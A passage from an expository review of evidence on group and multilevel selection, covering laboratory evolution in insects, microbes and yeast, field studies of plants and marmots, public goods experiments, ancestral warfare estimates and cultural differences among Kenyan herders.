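The response in population size therefore depended on both species having evolved in the same community. Selecting the best individuals within either species cannot act on a combination of genes from both species, because no individual carries it.

Differences between groups are not always heritable. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* describes an attempt to repeat the beetle result in a small fish by selecting for larger or smaller populations every six weeks. Neither line had changed after six rounds. The population heritability of population size was low and possibly negative, so large populations did not reliably give rise to large ones. The paper concludes that selection by group extinction may work only if populations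 are very small or exchange few migrants.

### Bacteria that help their neighbours

Population size and egg production are not cooperation as defined in the donation game, where helping reduces the helper's payoff by a known amount. Bacteria allow a closer test because experimenters can use some strains that produce something useful to others and some that don't.

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, engineered two strains of *Escherichia coli*, producers and non-producers. Producers released a molecule that switched on antibiotic resistance in any cell it reached, including non-producers. In medium with the antibiotic, cultures with more producers grew more, but non-producers grew faster within each culture because they didn't spend resources making the molecule. When the cultures started with sufficiently different mixtures, the producers'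 share fell in every culture but rose across all the cultures combined, which is the same Simpson's paradox as in the example of groups A and B.

The experimenters first set the mixtures themselves, but they also showed that chance could produce the differences between cultures if each culture grew from very few cells. This doesn't contradict Hamilton's result for random groups because only the founders of each culture are a random sample, as with Wilson's insect mothers.

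In 2004, Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling tested how the scale of competition affects cooperation in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. This bacterium releases siderophores, molecules that bind scarce iron so that nearby cells can absorb it. Cells that make none can use those of their neighbours. Some cultures grew from a single clone, which made relatedness high, and others grew from two. The researchers chose founders for the next round in one of two ways. Under global competition, they pooled all the cultures first, so productive ones contributed more founders. Under local competition, every culture contributed equally.

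High relatedness favoured siderophore producers. Local competition worked against them and reduced the effect of relatedness. The donation game shows the same pattern. The table gives the share of cooperators after one generation if founders come at random from a population that is half cooperators, with b = 3, c = 1 and fitness equal to 1 plus payoff.

| | One founder per group | Two founders per group |
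| --- | --- | --- |
| Global competition | 75% | 56% |
| Local competition | 50% | 44% |

Even when each group has a single founder, cooperators gain nothing under local competition, because an all-cooperator group sends out no more founders than an all-defector group. The bacterial experiments thus confirm the part of the theory that underlies soft selection and the cancellation effect.

### Groups of cells with new traits

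In the longest-running experiments on groups of cells, selection has produced traits that a single cell cannot have. In snowflake yeast, a form of baker's yeast, daughter cells stay attached to their mothers and form branching clusters. Larger clusters sink faster, so experimenters select for size by keeping the clusters that reach the bottom of a tube first.

Ozan Bozdag, William Ratcliff and colleagues reported in 2023 on 600 rounds of such selection, with five populations for each of three kinds of metabolism. According to a summary by Marín and colleagues, clusters that grew without oxygen became about 20,000 times larger, reaching a millimetre across, and about 10,000 times tougher. Their cells had become longer, which let the branches tangle, so a cluster could hold together even if a connection between cells broke. Clusters that had to use oxygen became only six times larger.

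In 2025 the same laboratory reported that yeast in ten of the populations had doubled its set of chromosomes within the first 50 days and kept the extra set for the next 950. Cells with extra chromosomes usually lose them again in laboratory populations. These cells kept them because the extra chromosomes make cells larger and longer, and such cells form larger clusters.

Experiments with these yeast clusters test whether selection on groups can build new group traits, rather than whether it can overcome selection within groups. Each cluster is a clone apart from new mutations, so nearly all the genetic variance lies between clusters. This prevents most of the conflict within clusters, as single-cell founders do in the simulations by Henriques and colleagues.

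In another 2025 experiment, Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey selected lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* for their ability to keep changing. Each lineage had to mutate back and forth between making cellulose and not making it. If a lineage failed, it died out and a copy of a successful one took its place. Eventually a stretch of DNA evolved that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as before, which made switching easy. A cell gains nothing from this until conditions change, but its descendants are more likely to survive the next change.

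### Conflict inside mice and worms

Experimenters set up the conflicts described so far, but house mice have a natural one between a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype and the mouse that carries it. A male with one copy passes it to around 95 per cent of his offspring instead of half, because the haplotype impairs sperm that lack it. But many versions of the haplotype kill every embryo that inherits two copies.

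If mating is random, these two strengths imply that the t haplotype should spread until 77 per cent of adults carry a copy, but carriers are much rarer in wild populations. (If males transmit the haplotype at rate m, the predicted share of carriers settles at 1 − √((1 − m)/m).)

In 1962 Lewontin suggested that selection between groups might help to explain such shortfalls. Some versions of the haplotype make males with two copies sterile instead of killing them. Mice breed in small groups, so all the males in a group may by chance be sterile, and the group then dies out. Lewontin's simulations showed that such extinctions could make the haplotype rarer. Marín and colleagues leave the study out of their count because, although it used data from real mice, its conclusion about groups rests on simulation. Other explanations don't require group extinction. For example, when a female mates with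 several males, a carrier's damaged sperm compete poorly with those of its rivals.

Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have their own DNA, which can also evolve by selection both within and between hosts. Bryan Gitschlag, Ann Tate and Maulik Patel (2020) studied a defective version in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* that multiplies within its host but lowers the host's fitness. Its spread inside a worm depended on the worm being well fed, because food stimulates the copying of mitochondrial DNA in developing egg cells. Food shortage also strengthened selection against worms that carried the defective DNA, but only if they lacked a gene for coping with stress. The relative strength of selection at the two levels therefore depends on the host's food supply as well as on the mutation.

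### From the laboratory to the wild

The main objection to the breeding experiments is that the experimenters made group selection unusually strong and prevented migration. In nature, four populations out of 48 rarely give rise to all the others. The conditions in Wade's beetle experiments also made it unusually easy for differences between groups to build up. If 16 adults contribute equally to each new population and none migrate, chance alone raises F_ST, the genetic measure of differences between groups, to about 0.25 after nine generations. Bowles's median for hunter-gatherers was 0.076. The experiments therefore show that groups can respond to selection, but not how often they do so in nature.

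Field biologists have tried to measure selection between groups in natural populations, mostly with contextual analysis. Goodnight describes the first such study, by Lori Stevens and colleagues in 1995, on the wildflower *Impatiens capensis*. The plants grew in continuous stands, so the researchers defined each plant's group as its neighbours within 25 centimetres. Larger plants produced more of the closed flowers that pollinate themselves, but plants with larger neighbours produced fewer. The two effects were about equally strong. For the open flowers, only a plant's own size mattered.

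Goodnight recognises this as soft selection, although it looks like a conflict between levels. A patch yields about the same however many plants share it, so a plant that grows larger takes from the others. Contextual analysis detects a group effect even though no patch outproduces another, as in the soft-selection version of the donation game.

*Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* provides more detailed estimates from 723 yellow-bellied marmots in 172 social groups in Colorado. The average strength of selection was 0.76 (standard error 0.26) for an individual's own social ties and 1.03 (standard error 0.43) for the structure of its group. The two estimates are similar, and the difference of 0.27 is well within the margin of error. Some of the group effects were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

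Selection at the individual and group levels partly conflicted. Adult female marmots raised more young if they were socially close to the rest of their group, but were more likely to survive hibernation in groups with less tightly clustered ties. These are different traits that affect different parts of a marmot's life, so their effects are not the cost and benefit of a single cooperative act.

The marmot study also challenges the argument that groups turn over too slowly for selection between them to matter. Marmots that reach adulthood live for about four years on average, while births, deaths and departures change the membership of their groups every year. In the two-level equation, however, turnover helps cooperation only if successful groups produce more daughter groups like themselves. Annual changes in membership don't ensure this, although marmot groups consist mostly of relatives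 and so may keep some of their traits.

Marín and colleagues review 21 contextual analyses of size or related traits in organisms from plants to humans. In some, the group effect was stronger than the individual effect and opposed it, and in others the two acted in the same direction. In ten, selection was stronger at the individual level. Marín and colleagues expect that studies finding no group effect were less likely to be published or to appear in their search, so the true balance probably favours individual selection more than these results suggest.

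These studies are evidence against the claim that a group's character has no effect on fitness outside the laboratory. They provide much less evidence about cooperation, since a plant's height or a beetle's size need not help other individuals. The review's total of 280 studies also calls for caution. The review counts a study as support if it measured selection at more than one level, even if individual selection proved stronger, and 180 of the studies were experiments rather than field observations.

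Contextual analysis also measures selection within one generation, but a population evolves only if the next generation inherits the effects of that selection. Goodnight wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet tested whether multilevel selection in nature leads to such evolution. Two decades later, the marmot study found selection at both levels and some heritability in individual social behaviour, but it did not show that the population had evolved in response.

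## Evidence from human groups

When groups compete, people can work out how the contest affects their own earnings and change their behaviour before anyone has reproduced or copied anyone else. If they then cooperate more, the cause may be a change in incentives rather than selection between groups. This problem does not arise in studies of beetles and bacteria.

### Contests in the laboratory

Most of these experiments use a public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the members, regardless of how much each put in.

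In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) had 192 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 units per round and could put them into a shared pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally among the group. A student therefore got back only half of each unit contributed. In a second version, the experimenters also paired the groups, and the poorer group in each pair paid the richer one twice the difference between their totals. The contest returned the other half of each unit to the contributor, so contributing no longer cost anything.

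The students played ten rounds of each version, in new groups every round. They earned 251 units on average without the contest and 333 with it. A student would earn 200 if nobody contributed and 400 if everybody contributed everything. Because the contest only moves money between groups, average contributions must have been about 5 of the 20 units without it and 13 with it. Contributions fell from round to round without the contest and stayed nearly constant with it.

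Within each group, contributors still earned one unit less than the others for every unit they contributed. The contest removed only the absolute loss from contributing. If earnings were offspring, contributing would be neutral in these randomly formed groups instead of dying out. This depends on the groups being small. If the losers pay s times the difference, each unit contributed returns (2 + s)/n units to the contributor in a group of n. In a group of 100, s would have to be 98 instead of 2 for contributing to cost nothing.

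Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport (2001), in *Egalitarian vs. Proportional Profit Sharing Rules in Multi-Level Collective Action Problems*, varied how the winners divided a prize. They assigned 48 students to three conditions of 80 rounds each, with new groups of four every round. Each student had 50 tokens per round, and each token put into the pot returned half a token. In two of the conditions, pairs of groups competed for 208 tokens, and a group's chance of winning equalled its share of the two groups' total contributions. The predictions in the table are equilibrium contributions, which means that no player could gain by changing only their own contribution.

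| | Predicted contribution | Average contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No competition | 0 | About 25 at first, then falling towards 0 |
| Winners share the prize equally | 6.5 | About 25 at first, then about 21 in the last 20 rounds |
| Winners share it in proportion to contributions | 45.5 | About 36 at first, and high throughout |

Proportional sharing produced the highest contributions, but it made the groups irrelevant to the prize, so each player was effectively competing alone against the seven others. A member's expected prize is 208 tokens times the group's chance of winning times the member's share of the group's contributions. The group's total cancels out, leaving 208 tokens times the member's share of what all eight players contributed. Equal sharing is a better test of group competition, and under that rule people contributed about three times as much as their own earnings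 justified.

Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2010), in *Cooperation in humans*, ranked groups by performance and awarded prizes accordingly. *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance* reports that the prizes ranged from 80 per cent of the endowment for the top group to 10 per cent for the bottom one. People contributed more when groups competed, and were more likely to see their group members as collaborators.

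### Incentives or selection

None of these contests involves selection between groups, because no group founds another and nobody inherits or copies a strategy from the winners. People contribute more because contributing pays better than before, or because they respond to rivalry itself.

*No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* reports that giving groups a threshold to reach, without any competition, raised cooperation as much as competition did. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, found that people contributed more when they saw how another group was doing, even though neither group affected the other's earnings.

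Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, came closer to selection by removing the lowest-earning groups from the game, and contributions were very high. They also ran versions in which groups were only compared, or in which the lowest-earning individuals were removed instead. But players who know that low-earning groups will be removed have a reason to contribute, and successful groups did not replace the removed ones. Wade's beetles, by contrast, could not anticipate which populations would found the next generation. To isolate selection in people, an experimenter would have to hide the competition from the players and pass the strategies of successful groups on to new players.

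The laboratory contests show how readily people cooperate when groups compete. An evolutionary history of group competition might explain this, but people might also cooperate because they calculate that it benefits them.

### Repeated interaction and group competition together

In *Super-additive cooperation*, Charles Efferson, Ernst Fehr and colleagues looked for traces of such a history by comparing simulated evolution with the behaviour of people in Papua New Guinea. The simulated agents and the people played the same game, in which one player gives part of an endowment to another, who then gives something back. Each player receives twice what the other gives up.

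In the simulations, a strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for answering the partner's last gift. Escalators answer with a larger gift if they can, and de-escalators with a smaller one. Ambiguous reciprocators increase small gifts but reduce large ones. The population has 40 groups of 24, and either 8 or 16 members of each group migrate every generation.

With 100 interactions between partners but no group competition, escalators often spread but never lasted. Once everybody opens generously, there is little room to escalate, so the tendency to escalate hardly affects payoffs and drifts by chance. Ambiguous reciprocators can invade some of the resulting populations, and de-escalators then replace these reciprocators. Cooperation lasted only when Efferson and colleagues excluded ambiguous reciprocity from the model.

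Group competition without repetition also usually failed to support cooperation. It did so only if migration was at the lower rate, the outcomes of contests depended as strongly on the groups' resources as the model allowed, and individuals migrated before playing. If they migrated between the game and the contest, they took their gains to other groups.

When repeated interaction and group competition were combined, cooperation often evolved even at the higher migration rate and from a population of entirely selfish individuals. Only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies was between groups, whereas the variance condition would require 50 per cent for a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. The smaller share was enough because repeated interaction had already made generosity profitable among generous partners, and group competition only had to keep generous groups from collapsing.

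This supports Cooney's prediction that reciprocity and group competition reinforce each other, but for a partly different reason. In Cooney's model, reciprocity reduces the temptation to defect, and defection is no longer advantageous among tit-for-tat players once δ exceeds c/b. In these simulations, c/b was one half and 100 interactions corresponded to a δ of 0.99, so cooperation should have been stable within a group even without competition between groups. It was not, because more flexible strategies could undermine it. Cooney had left open how group competition affects populations with more than two strategies, and these simulations suggest that it can keep reciprocity from breaking down.

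The field experiment involved members of the Ngenika and Perepka groups, who live about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands. Each player received five kina, about half a good day's wage for a labourer, and knew only whether their partner came from the same group. The second player stated in advance how much they would return for each possible gift.

People gave more to members of their own group. The odds of a larger opening gift were about six times as high with insiders as with outsiders, and the odds of a larger return were almost five times as high. Second players escalated with insiders and de-escalated with outsiders. In the simulations, only the two mechanisms together regularly produced this pattern.

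The match is suggestive, but many theories predict that people favour their own group, so the main evidence for this one is how second players responded to gifts. People could also have learned within their lifetimes to treat insiders and outsiders differently. Hostility between these two groups is not an obvious explanation, since nobody remembered any.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, adapted the design for AI agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in two teams of three. The model Qwen3 cooperated in 22 per cent of moves with repeated interaction, 23 per cent with team competition and 32 per cent with both. Phi4's respective rates were 21, 13 and 43 per cent, while Cogito cooperated most under team competition alone. The conditions also differed in whether agents were instructed to maximise their own score, their team's or both,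 and agents met teammates in the combined condition but not under team competition alone. These differences could account for much of the effect. The experiment also did not include reproduction of strategies.

### How different human groups are

The variance condition requires a measure of how much real groups differ. Researchers use F_ST, the share of the total variation in a trait that lies between groups. For two groups of equal size, it is

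F_ST = [½(p₁ − p̄)² + ½(p₂ − p̄)²] / [p̄(1 − p̄)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group with the trait and p̄ is their average. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other have it, F_ST is 0.36, as for cooperators in groups A and B. With 60 and 40 per cent it is only 0.04.

For genetic F_ST, the trait is a genetic variant, and researchers combine the results for many variants. For cultural F_ST, the trait can be agreement with a statement about how people should behave. In 2009, Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared the two, calculating cultural F_ST from a survey of attitudes in neighbouring countries. Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis* quotes their conclusion that there is "much greater scope for multilevel selection on human culture than on human genes".

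Migration is the usual explanation for why human groups differ more in culture than in genes. Migrants pass on their genes, which makes groups more alike genetically, but they or their children may adopt local customs.

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, measured cultural differences at a smaller scale. They asked 759 people from four herding groups in northern Kenya (the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana) whether they agreed with 49 statements about topics such as raiding, marriage and punishment. Average F_ST was between 0.087 and 0.215 for pairs of ethnic groups, but at most 0.058 for clans or territorial sections within an ethnic group.

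The table applies two conditions for the spread of cooperation to these values. In the donation game, b/c must exceed 1/F_ST. The last column gives the highest cost at which altruism can spread in large groups without sharing, according to Bowles's model of war. The calculation assumes that war causes 14 per cent of deaths and that altruists strongly affect who wins.

| Groups compared | F_ST | Donation game: b/c above | War model: highest cost |
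| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genes, 27 adjacent Congolese ethnic groups (largest value) | 0.002 | 500 | 0.002 |
| Genes, !Kung groups | 0.007 | 143 | 0.008 |
| Genes, seven groups in Arnhem Land, Australia | 0.040 | 25 | 0.047 |
| Genes, median for hunter-gatherers | 0.075 | 13 | 0.091 |
| Norms, within Kenyan ethnic groups | 0.002–0.058 | 17–500 | 0.002–0.069 |
| Norms, between Kenyan ethnic groups | 0.087–0.215 | 5–11 | 0.107–0.307 |

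Even the largest cultural difference is too small for costly cooperation to spread in the running example. With b = 3, the product of benefit and F_ST is 0.65, below the cost of 1. Cultural variation makes it easier for such cooperation to spread, but without assortment, reciprocity or contests between groups, the benefit must still be several times the cost.

The table also uses F_ST for a broad set of traits in place of F_ST for cooperation. Selection between groups depends on how much groups differ in the cooperative trait itself, which could be more or less than they differ in marriage customs or in genes that are not under selection. For cultural traits, the disadvantage of cooperating is a lower chance of being imitated, rather than fewer children.

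Large genetic differences between groups don't seem to explain why humans cooperate much more than chimpanzees. *Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals* cites research by Langergraber and colleagues, who found similar genetic differences between groups in both species.

### Deaths in ancestral warfare

In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) combined evidence from 15 archaeological sites or sets of sites with ethnographic studies of eight populations. The share of deaths due to war ranged from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46 per cent at a site in Nubia. The average was 14 per cent in both the archaeological and the ethnographic evidence.

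To use this figure in his model, Bowles converts it into a frequency of contests that destroy the losing group. A group loses half its contests on average, so if war causes a fraction d of deaths, the probability of a contest per generation is 2d. For d = 0.14 this is 0.28, or one contest every 3.6 generations. The highest cost at which altruism can spread in large groups is then

c* = 2 × 0.28 × v × F_ST/(1 − F_ST).

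Here v measures how steeply a group's chance of survival rises with its share of altruists when the two groups are almost evenly matched. Bowles uses v = 2, so a group with 10 percentage points more altruists survives 60 per cent of contests. With the median F_ST of 0.075, c* is 0.091.

Bowles imagines warriors who run a 20 per cent risk of dying in each war their group wins, while other members face no risk. If the group loses, everyone in it dies. The warriors' cost is therefore 0.2d, or 0.028, which is well below 0.091, so their trait would spread.

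The result depends heavily on v, which Bowles says nobody can estimate for hunter-gatherers. His 2006 paper used v = 0.5, which lowers c* to 0.023, and the warriors' trait would then die out in large groups. Even at v = 2, the trait spreads only if F_ST exceeds about 0.024. The Arnhem Land groups meet this condition, but the !Kung groups do not.

The death rates are also uncertain. Bowles lists errors in both directions:

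- Archaeologists may be more likely to study and publish burials with signs of violence, and they often cannot tell whether the killer came from another group.
- Many wounds leave no mark on bone. Among arrow wounds that US Army surgeons treated in the nineteenth century, fewer than a third had struck bone.
- Many foragers did not bury their dead, and most bones are missing even from the skeletons that survive.
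- Some recent foragers may be peaceful only because states suppressed their wars.

Researchers still disagree about whether war is old or recent in human evolution. Some cite lethal raids among chimpanzees as evidence that it is old. Others think it is recent and point to bonobos, which do not kill members of other groups in this way. Bowles cites the very slow growth of the human population before 20,000 years ago as evidence of frequent war, since forager populations can grow by more than 2 per cent a year in peacetime. But disease or famine could also have kept numbers down.

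Even an exact death rate would not be enough to determine how much war favoured altruism. Efferson and colleagues point out that one would also need to know who died and, because of the cancellation effect, which groups fought each other. Bowles concludes only that war may have been frequent and lethal enough for costly altruism to spread, not that altruism actually evolved this way.

### Whom Kenyan herders help

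Handley and Mathew tested whether cultural differences predict cooperation among four peoples who compete for pasture and water and raid each other's cattle. Success in this competition affects how fast each people grows. If competition between cultural groups shaped people's norms, these norms should require more help for strangers from culturally similar groups than for other strangers.

Participants heard 16 short stories in which a person could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. In each participant's stories, the stranger always had the same affiliation, such as a different clan or ethnic group. Participants judged whether the person had acted rightly. When the cultural F_ST between the participant's group and the stranger's group rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted probability of approving cooperation fell by nearly half. Geographic distance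 had no significant effect.

F_ST and distance are strongly correlated (0.93), so it's hard to tell their effects apart. Handley and Mathew reply that differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation best and were less closely correlated with distance (0.63).

Another weakness of the design is that most participants whose stories involved another ethnic group heard only that the stranger came from a neighbouring one. Handley and Mathew therefore assigned all these participants the same F_ST, the average over the six pairs of ethnic groups. So the result comes largely from comparing attitudes to people inside and outside one's own ethnic group, and most theories predict that these attitudes differ.

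Responses about the only specific pair of ethnic groups in the stories did not fit the prediction. Rendille participants approved more often of helping the Samburu than of helping another Rendille clan, although the other clan was culturally closer. Handley and Mathew suggest that the Rendille, who are few and militarily weak, need good relations with their stronger neighbours. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that alliances can override cultural similarity.

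The stories also measure what people approve of rather than what they do. However, they fit the herders' behaviour in one respect, since all four peoples have norms that allow raids on other ethnic groups but discourage raids on their own group.

### Reputation, self-interest and imitation

One rival explanation is that people's concern for their reputation evolved in small groups, where they were likely to meet a stranger from their own community again. A bad reputation could do them much more harm than needless kindness to somebody they never met again. People would then treat even a single meeting as the start of a relationship. Handley and Mathew object that distance should then have affected whom people were willing to help, but their data can hardly rule this out because distance and culture are so closely related. Efferson and colleagues object that repeated interaction alone did not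 sustain cooperation in their simulations, so it could not have produced such a psychology by itself. Their objection is stronger, but it depends on which strategies can arise.

Another possibility is that people design norms to suit themselves. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* accepts that cultural groups compete but argues that people evaluate and change their institutions instead of adopting them without question. Groups could then become cooperative because their members see the advantages, without having to outcompete less cooperative groups.

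Handley and Mathew answer with the example of cattle raiding, which causes about half of all deaths among adult men in one Turkana area. Herders know the danger, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace with other peoples. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on other ethnic groups while protecting nearly a million fellow Turkana, most of whom any one herder will never meet. If people simply chose the norms that benefited them, we would expect more peace between ethnic groups. But a ban on raiding also needs enforcement, and elders can punish their own warriors more easily than those of another people. The boundary of cooperation may therefore depend on how widely norms can be enforced.

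Critics also point out that people copy successful individuals, which should help defectors spread within a group. Handley and Mathew answer that breaking a local norm often leaves a person worse off. Turkana men beat and fine a warrior of their own age group who shows cowardice in a raid, so others have little reason to copy him. Someone who adopted another group's norm alone would also do badly in their own group, which keeps the groups different.

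If punishment works this well, following the norm no longer lowers an individual's payoff, as cooperating does in the donation game. Selection within groups then preserves whatever norm is already common, as in the stag hunt. Competition between groups can favour more productive norms without having to outweigh a constant advantage for defectors, so the F_ST thresholds in the table do not apply to such norms. However, punishing others still lowers the punisher's own payoff.

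There is little evidence on whether cultural group selection operates outside humans. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, a 2026 review, cites the Kenyan study in support of cultural group selection but notes that bonobo groups with different prey preferences still tolerate each other. Bonobos are a weak test, however, because the review also describes cultural group selection as unlikely to matter in other animals.
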